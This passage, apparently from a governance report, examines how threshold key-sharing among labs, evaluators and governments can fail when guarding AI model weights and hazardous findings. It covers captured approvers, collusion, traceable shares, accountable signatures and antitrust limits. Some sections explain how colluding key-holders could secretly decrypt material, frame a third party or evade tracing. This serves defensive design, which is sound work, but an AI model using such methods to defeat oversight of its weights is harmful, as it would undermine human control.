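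Binance's loss, the largest theft on record, also shows the danger of having nobody review individual requests. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains that exchanges let busy wallets pay customers without a human approver. The hackers did not steal Binance's keys, because its own systems signed the payments they requested. A government office that automatically released its part of a key to any approved AI program would have a similar weakness, because an attacker who could add a program to the approved list would not need the key.

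### The Clipper chip

In the cryptocurrency cases, an outsider took control of the approvers. Critics of the Clipper chip, a US government plan to give itself access to encrypted calls, objected that the approvers had never been independent.

The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. The chip would encrypt telephone calls with a strong cipher designed by the NSA, and the government would keep a copy of every chip's key so that police could listen with legal authority, an arrangement called key escrow. The government split each 80-bit key into two 80-bit components. Rebuilding the key required both components, and neither alone revealed anything about it, so this was a 2-of-2 rule.

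In February 1994, the administration named NIST, part of the Commerce Department, and a division of the Treasury Department as the two key-holders. An agency that wanted to decrypt a call would certify to both that it had legal authority for the wiretap, and each would then release its component of the key.

Supporters rightly pointed out that a corrupt official or a thief in one agency would get nothing useful. But both agencies answered to the same president, as did the FBI, which wanted to listen in. Civil liberties groups argued that at least one component should be held outside the executive branch, perhaps by the courts or a private body. The written procedures added to their suspicion, because violating them would not be grounds for excluding a recording from a trial.

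Critics also objected to the secrecy of the cipher, which kept independent experts from examining it freely. They argued that foreign customers were unlikely to buy telephones that the US government could listen to, that criminals could choose other encryption, and that a store of everyone's keys would be a tempting target for spies. NIST received about 320 comments on the proposed standard, nearly all hostile.

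In July 1994, Vice President Al Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell that a future system would have to allow private escrow agents. That year, the AT&T researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while making the escrowed key useless to the police. Few customers outside the government bought the devices, and the plan faded away.

There is no public evidence that either agency misused a key, but so few chips were in use that there was little to misuse. The argument against the split therefore rests on its design. It is still a strong argument, because the split could stop a dishonest clerk but not a president who gave both agencies the same order. The same would be true if the US government split the key to a model's weights between the NSA and the Commerce Department, whose secretary acted at the president's direction in the export-control order of June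 2026.

### Routes to control over an evaluator or trustee

An evaluator or trustee is more independent of a government or lab than one federal agency is of another, but it can lose that independence in several ways.

Whoever chooses a key-holder can choose someone likely to agree with them, and whoever can dismiss a key-holder can punish a refusal. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust would eventually choose a majority of its directors, and that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. That clause protects the company if the trustees behave badly, but it also makes them a weaker check on the shareholders.

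Even approvers whom nobody can formally dismiss may have to give way. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many investors wanted him back, and he returned within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

The best evidence on how funding affects approvers' independence comes from pollution inspections in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) compared this system with one in which auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59 percent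 did. The new system made auditors 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants also cut their pollution. Because several things changed together, the result does not show how much of the improvement came from the change in how auditors were paid.

A model's dangerous abilities are harder to measure than factory smoke, so an AI evaluator has more room to slant its findings than a pollution auditor does. It may depend on the lab for access as well as money, so an evaluator that reports an unwelcome result could get less time with the next model, or none.

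An approver's true ownership is harder to detect than a fee paid to it. For decades, the Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments. In 2020, journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged many of its machines so the agencies could read the messages. If Crypto AG had been a key-holder, it would have appeared to be a neutral Swiss member of the group.

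An organisation can be independent even if the person who votes on its behalf has ties to the lab. A senior tester at an evaluator may hope to work at the lab, or may have worked there and still own its shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the terms after journalists reported them. A former employee under such an agreement could hardly have served as an outside check. Excluding everyone with ties to a lab would rule out many of the people who understand its models, so it may be better to require approvers to sell their shares in the lab and wait a year before taking a job there.

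A court or government can order a key-holder to hand over its share and forbid it to tell the others. In 2013, the FBI was investigating one user of Lavabit, an encrypted email service run by Ladar Levison. A US court ordered Levison to surrender the key that protected all of the service's roughly 400,000 users, and he could not tell them. The court fined him $5,000 a day until he complied, and he then closed the service.

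Compulsion is sometimes legitimate. A court might rightly order the lab and the evaluator to release a warning they had agreed to suppress, and a judge is more accountable than someone who steals key shares. But if all the key-holders are in one country, its government can probably collect every share. Having holders in several countries makes this harder, but it also slows meetings and brings in more than one set of export rules.

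### A test for a proposed list of key-holders

These routes suggest a test that needs only the list, the threshold and some honest answers. For a k-of-n rule:

1. Beside each key-holder, write down everyone who could decide its vote. Include whoever can dismiss it, whoever provides income or access it could not do without, its voting staff's likely employers, and the governments that can give it orders. Add whoever supplies its software and whoever tells it what it is approving.
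2. Count how many key-holders each of these names appears beside.
3. A name that appears beside k or more can open the material alone. A name that appears beside more than n − k can block every request alone.
4. Find the smallest number of names that together cover k key-holders. This is the effective threshold, the number of controllers an attacker really has to win over.

Ronin required five signatures, but its effective threshold was one party because Sky Mavis could produce all five. The effective threshold was also one at Bybit, where Safe supplied the interface every signer used, and for Clipper, where both agencies answered to the same president.

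Suppose that five bodies are to guard a set of weights under a 3-of-5 rule, and that they all use separate software:

| First list | Who could decide its vote | Revised list | Who could decide its vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| American lab | Its management, US government | American lab | Its management, US government |
| American evaluator paid by the lab | The lab's management, US government | Canadian evaluator paid by a foundation | The foundation, Canadian government |
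| American university | US government | Swiss university | Swiss government |
| US testing agency | US government | US testing agency | US government |
| British safety institute | British government | British safety institute | British government |

On the first list, the US government appears beside four of the five key-holders, so it can open the weights or block their use alone, and the effective threshold is one. On the revised list, it appears beside two and needs at least one other controller to do either, so the effective threshold is two. For a k-of-n rule, no name should appear beside more than k − 1 or n − k key-holders, whichever is smaller. For a 3-of-5 rule, that limit is two. If the lab supplied all five key-holders with their approval software, its name would appear beside all of them, and the effective threshold would fall back to one.

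Control is a matter of degree, and a strict reading could disqualify almost everyone. One test is what would happen to the key-holder if it refused a request from the party in question. An evaluator that would lose 5 percent of its income is probably still independent, while one that would have to dismiss half its staff is not. It also helps to ask whether the key-holder has ever refused that party, and what happened next. The test would miss hidden ties such as Crypto AG's. Because the answers can change, as they did at Ronin within a single month, the group should repeat the test every year and after any change of owner, supplier or funding.

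Under the 2-of-3 rule for the pathogen appendix, no party may control more than one approver. If the lab pays most of the evaluator's income, it controls both its own approval and the evaluator's, and can open the appendix alone. The government office would have the same power if it chose and paid the evaluator. The evaluator's money would have to come from a fund that neither of them controls, such as one supported by several foundations or by a levy on many AI developers.

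## Approvers who collude

Even on the revised list of five key-holders, where no outsider controls more than two votes, three of the five could privately agree to act together. This would be harder to notice than the other failures, because they can open the material without removing or changing anything. The group discovers a lost share or a tied vote when nothing opens, and the owner of a wallet emptied by thieves eventually notices that the money is gone.

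In the toy version of Shamir's scheme, the lab's share of the appendix key is the point (1, 14) and the evaluator's is (2, 0). If they read their numbers to each other over the phone, they can redraw the line, 11 + 3x, and read off the secret, 11. They can then decrypt a copy of the appendix on a laptop. The original file is unchanged, the government office's share still works, and no server has recorded a request.

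The lab and the evaluator can also work out the office's share, because the line's height at position 3 is 11 + 9 = 20, which is 3 modulo 17. If the secret later came out, they could leak that share too and blame the office. Boneh, Partap and Rotem warn in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing* that this kind of framing is possible in the most common systems for shared decryption.

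### What workplace fraud suggests

The best figures on people colluding to get around controls come from ordinary workplace fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, surveys investigators every two years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases they described, from 143 countries and territories.

| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss |
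|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

About half of the cases involved collusion, and the median loss was almost six times as high when three or more people took part as when one person acted alone. Losses were also higher when employees colluded with customers or suppliers than with colleagues. This is a reason not to assume that key-holders from separate organisations will keep each other honest.

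The survey covers only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who did it, so it leaves out groups that nobody caught and probably understates collusion. But each examiner described the largest case they had investigated, and collusive frauds tend to be larger, which pushes the figure up. Many of the victims also had no divided duties to defeat, and examiners blamed a third of the cases mainly on a lack of internal controls. The figures therefore show that collusion is common in serious fraud, but we can't use them to estimate how likely a given pair of key-holders is to collude.

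A typical fraud went on for 12 months before anyone detected it, even though missing money, unlike a secretly opened appendix, leaves a gap in the accounts.

### Tracing a share that someone sells

Cryptographers have tried to find ways to trace leaked shares to the person who leaked them. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) describes a hypothetical buyer who advertises online for shares of someone's secret and pays $100 for each. The buyer asks for the shares in a disguised form that no court could link to the seller. A shareholder who needs the money has little reason to refuse, because one share is useless to the buyer on its own, and the secret will get out anyway if enough others sell.

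Their remedy builds each share from two parts, one containing something only the key-holder knows and the other depending on a secret only the dealer knows. The dealer's secret makes it possible to trace a leak and prove it to a judge. The key-holder's part protects honest key-holders, because a dealer who knew the whole share could fake the evidence against them. The scheme requires a threshold of at least four, so it would not work for the 2-of-3 appendix. The investigator also has to obtain the material the sellers handed over, perhaps by posing as the buyer.

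A later method, by Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Traceable Secret Sharing*, works with Shamir's scheme itself. Suppose the evaluator hides its share, the point (2, 0), inside a program and sells the program. The buyer enters one more share and the program returns the key. An investigator who gets a copy can identify the seller as follows:

1. The investigator enters a made-up share at position 3 with height 0. The program answers 0.
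2. The investigator enters position 3 again with height 1. The program answers 15, which is the same as −2 modulo 17.
3. The program draws a line through its hidden point and the point it receives, and reports where the line crosses the vertical axis. The line tips on the hidden point like a see-saw. Since raising one side by 1 lowered the crossing by 2, the hidden point must be twice as far from the axis as it is from position 3.
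4. That puts it at position 2, which belongs to the evaluator. If the program had contained the lab's share, at position 1, the crossing would have fallen by only half a step.

In the real scheme, each key-holder gets a random position from a very large range, so the position identifies its owner. This makes each share twice as long as an ordinary one, which hardly matters for a 32-byte key.

This works only if the program answers queries about made-up shares. If the group has published numbers for checking shares, as in Feldman's method, a careful seller could write a program that rejects made-up ones. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) finds that it is easy to build programs that escape every earlier tracing method. It offers stronger schemes, but *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) proves an impossibility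 result for programs that remember earlier queries.

A more basic limit is that if enough key-holders collude to reach the threshold, they can rebuild the secret and sell it instead of their shares. Boneh and colleagues point out that the secret is the same whoever rebuilt it. Traceable sharing could therefore expose an evaluator that sells its one share to a stranger, but not a lab and an evaluator that open the appendix together.

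Researchers have proposed two ways to catch a colluding group large enough to reach the threshold. The first applies when a shared private key protects many files, such as a lab's hundred reports. Colluders might sell a program that decrypts any of these files, and Boneh, Partap and Rotem's work on shared decryption shows how to trace such a program to at least one of its makers. The colluders could avoid being traced by running an anonymous service that decrypts files on request and shuts down if it receives a suspicious one. If the buyer wants only one report, the colluders could decrypt it and sell the text.

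The other approach is to make colluders worry that one of them will report the rest. Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024) designed a form of secret sharing in which a participant in an illegal reconstruction can prove to a judge that it took place. According to a summary by IACR (2025), the scheme guarantees that any leak of the secret produces such a proof, as long as there is no large coalition of people who trust each other. This condition is a serious weakness for small groups. Under a 2-of-3 rule, two parties are enough to reconstruct the secret, and a lab and an evaluator that have worked together for years may trust each other completely.

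### Signatures that name the signers

An ordinary threshold signature shows that enough key-holders approved a request, but not which ones. *Accountable-Subgroup Multisignatures*, by Micali, Ohta and Reyzin, develops signatures that prove exactly who took part. In the modern versions that Boneh and Komlo describe, one group of signers also can't produce a signature that implicates another group. If a machine loads model weights only when it receives such a signature, every approved use comes with a record of who approved it. Key-holders can still replace their shares periodically without changing the group's public key, as Boneh, Partap and Rotem showed in *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*.

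Naming the signers publicly could expose them to threats or lobbying. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (2022) proposes a compromise in which the signature hides the signers' identities from the public, but anyone with a secret tracing key can identify them. An auditor or a court could hold that key. The group would have to trust the key holder to keep the names secret and to trace the signers when something seems wrong.

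Accountable signatures give much better protection against collusion than traceable shares, provided that colluders have to sign. Nobody needs a signature to run the weights if the lab has an unprotected copy, or if the key-holders' shares can decrypt the file on any laptop. The group could instead keep each share inside a tamper-resistant device that takes part in a decryption only after recording the request and the device owner's signature. Colluders would then have to break into the devices or leave a signed record of their request.

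### Key-holders who keep their shares to themselves

These schemes try to stop key-holders from secretly combining their shares. Self-interested key-holders may also refuse to combine them when they should. *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (Halpern and Teague, 2004) assumes that each key-holder's first priority is to learn the secret, and the second is for as few others as possible to learn it. Three rival governments that share the key to a code-breaking method could have these priorities.

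Suppose all three shares are necessary and the governments have to send them at the same moment. If the other two send their shares, a government will learn the secret whether or not it sends its own, and by holding back it will be the only one to learn it. If either of the others holds back, it won't learn the secret whatever it does. Holding back is therefore never worse than sending, and sometimes better, so all three hold back and none of them learns the secret.

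Repeating the exchange a fixed number of times doesn't help. In the last round, nobody has a reason to send anything. Since everyone knows this, nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before either, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Halpern and Teague prove that any method with a known limit on its length fails in this way.

Their solution makes the last round unpredictable. In a simple version, each government tosses a coin in every round and should send its share only if the coin lands heads. Then they all reveal how their coins landed. If someone got heads but sent nothing, the others stop for good. If nobody cheated but the secret has not come out, the dealer issues fresh shares and the governments try again.

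Suppose a government values learning the secret alone at 10, everyone learning it at 4, and nobody learning it at 0. A government that gets heads and holds back will learn the secret alone only if both of the others also got heads, which happens one time in four. Otherwise the process ends and nobody learns the secret. Cheating is therefore worth 10 × ¼ = 2.5 on average, which is less than the 4 it would get by being honest.

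In the simple version, a government can learn the secret alone without cheating. If exactly two coins land heads, the third government receives two shares and adds its own. In the full protocol, the governments first exchange disguised information about their coins and send shares only if all three got heads or exactly one did, so either everyone learns the secret or nobody does. With fair coins, a cheater now succeeds half the time, which is too often with these payoffs, so the governments need coins that land heads less often. At 40 percent heads, a cheater succeeds about 31 percent of the time, and cheating is worth 3.1. The process then takes 78 rounds of messages on average, which is easy for computers but too many for officials in a meeting. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025) notes that there is no upper limit on how long it could take.

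The protocol also needs someone to issue new shares, messages that arrive on time, and a rough idea of how much each party values being the only one to know. It can't work when there are only two parties and both must contribute. *Fairness with an Honest Minority and a Rational Majority* (Ong, Parkes and colleagues, 2008) shows that a much simpler protocol with only two rounds is possible when a small honest minority is present among many self-interested parties.

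How much this matters for AI depends on whether the key-holders want to keep the secret from each other. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) gives the example of heirs who each hold a share of the secret location of a pot of gold. An attack on encryption is a bit like the gold, because it is worth more to a spy agency when nobody else has it. The lab, the evaluator and the office have less reason to compete over the pathogen appendix, which all of them may want vaccine makers to read. A secure enclave can also remove the problem by collecting the shares and giving the result to everyone or to no one.

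The same distrust gives some protection against collusion. Two key-holders who each want sole possession of the secret have no safe way to exchange shares, since each would prefer to receive the other's share without sending their own. But this won't stop people who trust each other, or a key-holder who only wants to be paid.

### Making collusion riskier

Since cryptography can't expose every secret agreement, the group also has to make such agreements less attractive. ACFE compares organisations that had various controls when the fraud occurred with organisations that did not:

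| Control | Organisations that had it | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Months to detection, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job rotation or mandatory holidays | 27% | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 and 12 |
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 and 16 |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | 14% | $100,000 | $108,000 | 8 and 12 |

These comparisons are observational. An organisation that rotates its staff probably has other good controls too, so rotation may explain only part of the difference.

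Rotating key-holders makes it harder for them to build the trust that collusion needs, and a successor may notice something odd. Rotation suits people who approve the use of weights, as long as the group refreshes the shares at each handover. It is a poor fit for key-holders who must read a hazardous finding, because each replacement is another person who will remember it.

Choosing key-holders with opposed interests also helps, because two rival labs are unlikely to help each other steal weights. But rivals can have the same interest in a particular decision. If a finding would embarrass the whole industry, both labs might want to bury it, and under a 2-of-3 rule their two refusals are enough to block its release. The group should therefore ask who would gain from each act, including keeping something locked, and make sure that any set of key-holders large enough to decide the outcome includes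 someone who would lose by it. Opposed interests also make deadlock more likely, so they suit publishing weights better than sending an urgent warning.

A public log of every opening lets outsiders question requests they did not expect. If the existence of a request is sensitive, the group can publish a hash immediately and the details later. The log is useful only if the devices that hold the shares write to it automatically, because colluders won't report themselves.

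Legal penalties are weaker in practice than on paper. In the ACFE cases, victims referred 54 percent of frauds to law enforcement, and 72 percent of those referrals ended in a conviction, so only about two in five known frauds led to a conviction. Of the organisations that did not refer a case, 35 percent cited fear of bad publicity, and an AI lab would have the same fear. The key-holders could agree in advance that any of them who discovers a secret opening must report it to prosecutors, so that the decision would not be left to whoever is most embarrassed by it.

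Rewarding people who report an approach may be the most promising deterrent, even though ACFE found only a small difference in losses. Tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as any other method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Anyone organising a collusion also has to reveal the plan to each person they try to recruit. If each of those people independently has a 30 percent chance of reporting it, a key-holder who needs one partner, as under 2-of-3, runs a 30 percent risk of exposure. The risk rises to 51 percent with two partners, as under 3-of-5, and to 66 percent with three.

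Suppose the organiser gains $1 million if the plan succeeds and nothing if someone reports it. Under a 2-of-3 scheme, the penalty for being reported must exceed about $2.3 million for the organiser to lose money on average. Under 3-of-5, about $960,000 is enough. In practice the organiser will first approach whoever seems most likely to agree, so the real risks of being reported are lower.

Competition authorities encourage companies in a cartel, a group that secretly fixes prices, to report it. The US Justice Department, for example, does not prosecute the first member to confess, so each member has a reason to report before the others do. The key-holders' agreement could likewise protect the first colluder to come forward. It should require evidence from that person, because otherwise a false accusation would be an easy way to remove a key-holder who keeps voting no.

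### When rival labs agree to hold back

An open agreement among rival labs to withhold dangerous models might count as unlawful collusion under antitrust law, even if every lab means well.

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, explains that the case rests mainly on events six days earlier, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing down and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The subscribers argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

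The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. They argue that rivals may not "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". But a lab may be unwilling to slow down alone. The lawsuit cites a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described intense competitive pressure against doing so.

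No court has yet decided whether there was an agreement. Four executives who praise the same idea in public have not necessarily promised each other anything, and American law generally allows companies to make similar choices independently. But if the subscribers can prove an agreement, good intentions may not make it legal. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers and rejected the argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

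The legal risk of a release condition depends largely on who holds the keys and what they control. A rule that no lab may launch a model until three of its four competitors agree would be very hard to defend, because the competitors could use it to delay a better product. The arrangement for the pathogen appendix looks much safer because it includes only one AI developer and restricts a dangerous document rather than a product customers want to buy. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Labs that share warnings about their findings could follow this precedent by leaving out prices, launch dates and product plans.

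In the essay, Amodei recognised the problem and asked the government to mediate safety talks between labs, or at least to enable them with a narrow antitrust waiver. OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

A broad exemption could shelter labs that hold back models to keep prices high. Regulators could instead publish guidance on what labs may agree, but it would not bind private plaintiffs such as the subscribers who filed the September lawsuit. Informal encouragement from officials is not a reliable defence either, and the Supreme Court rejected it when a group of oil companies raised it in 1940. A narrow law would give the labs more certainty. It could protect agreements to withhold specified hazardous findings for a limited time, require the labs to file each agreement with a regulator, and leave agreements about ordinary product releases open to lawsuits.
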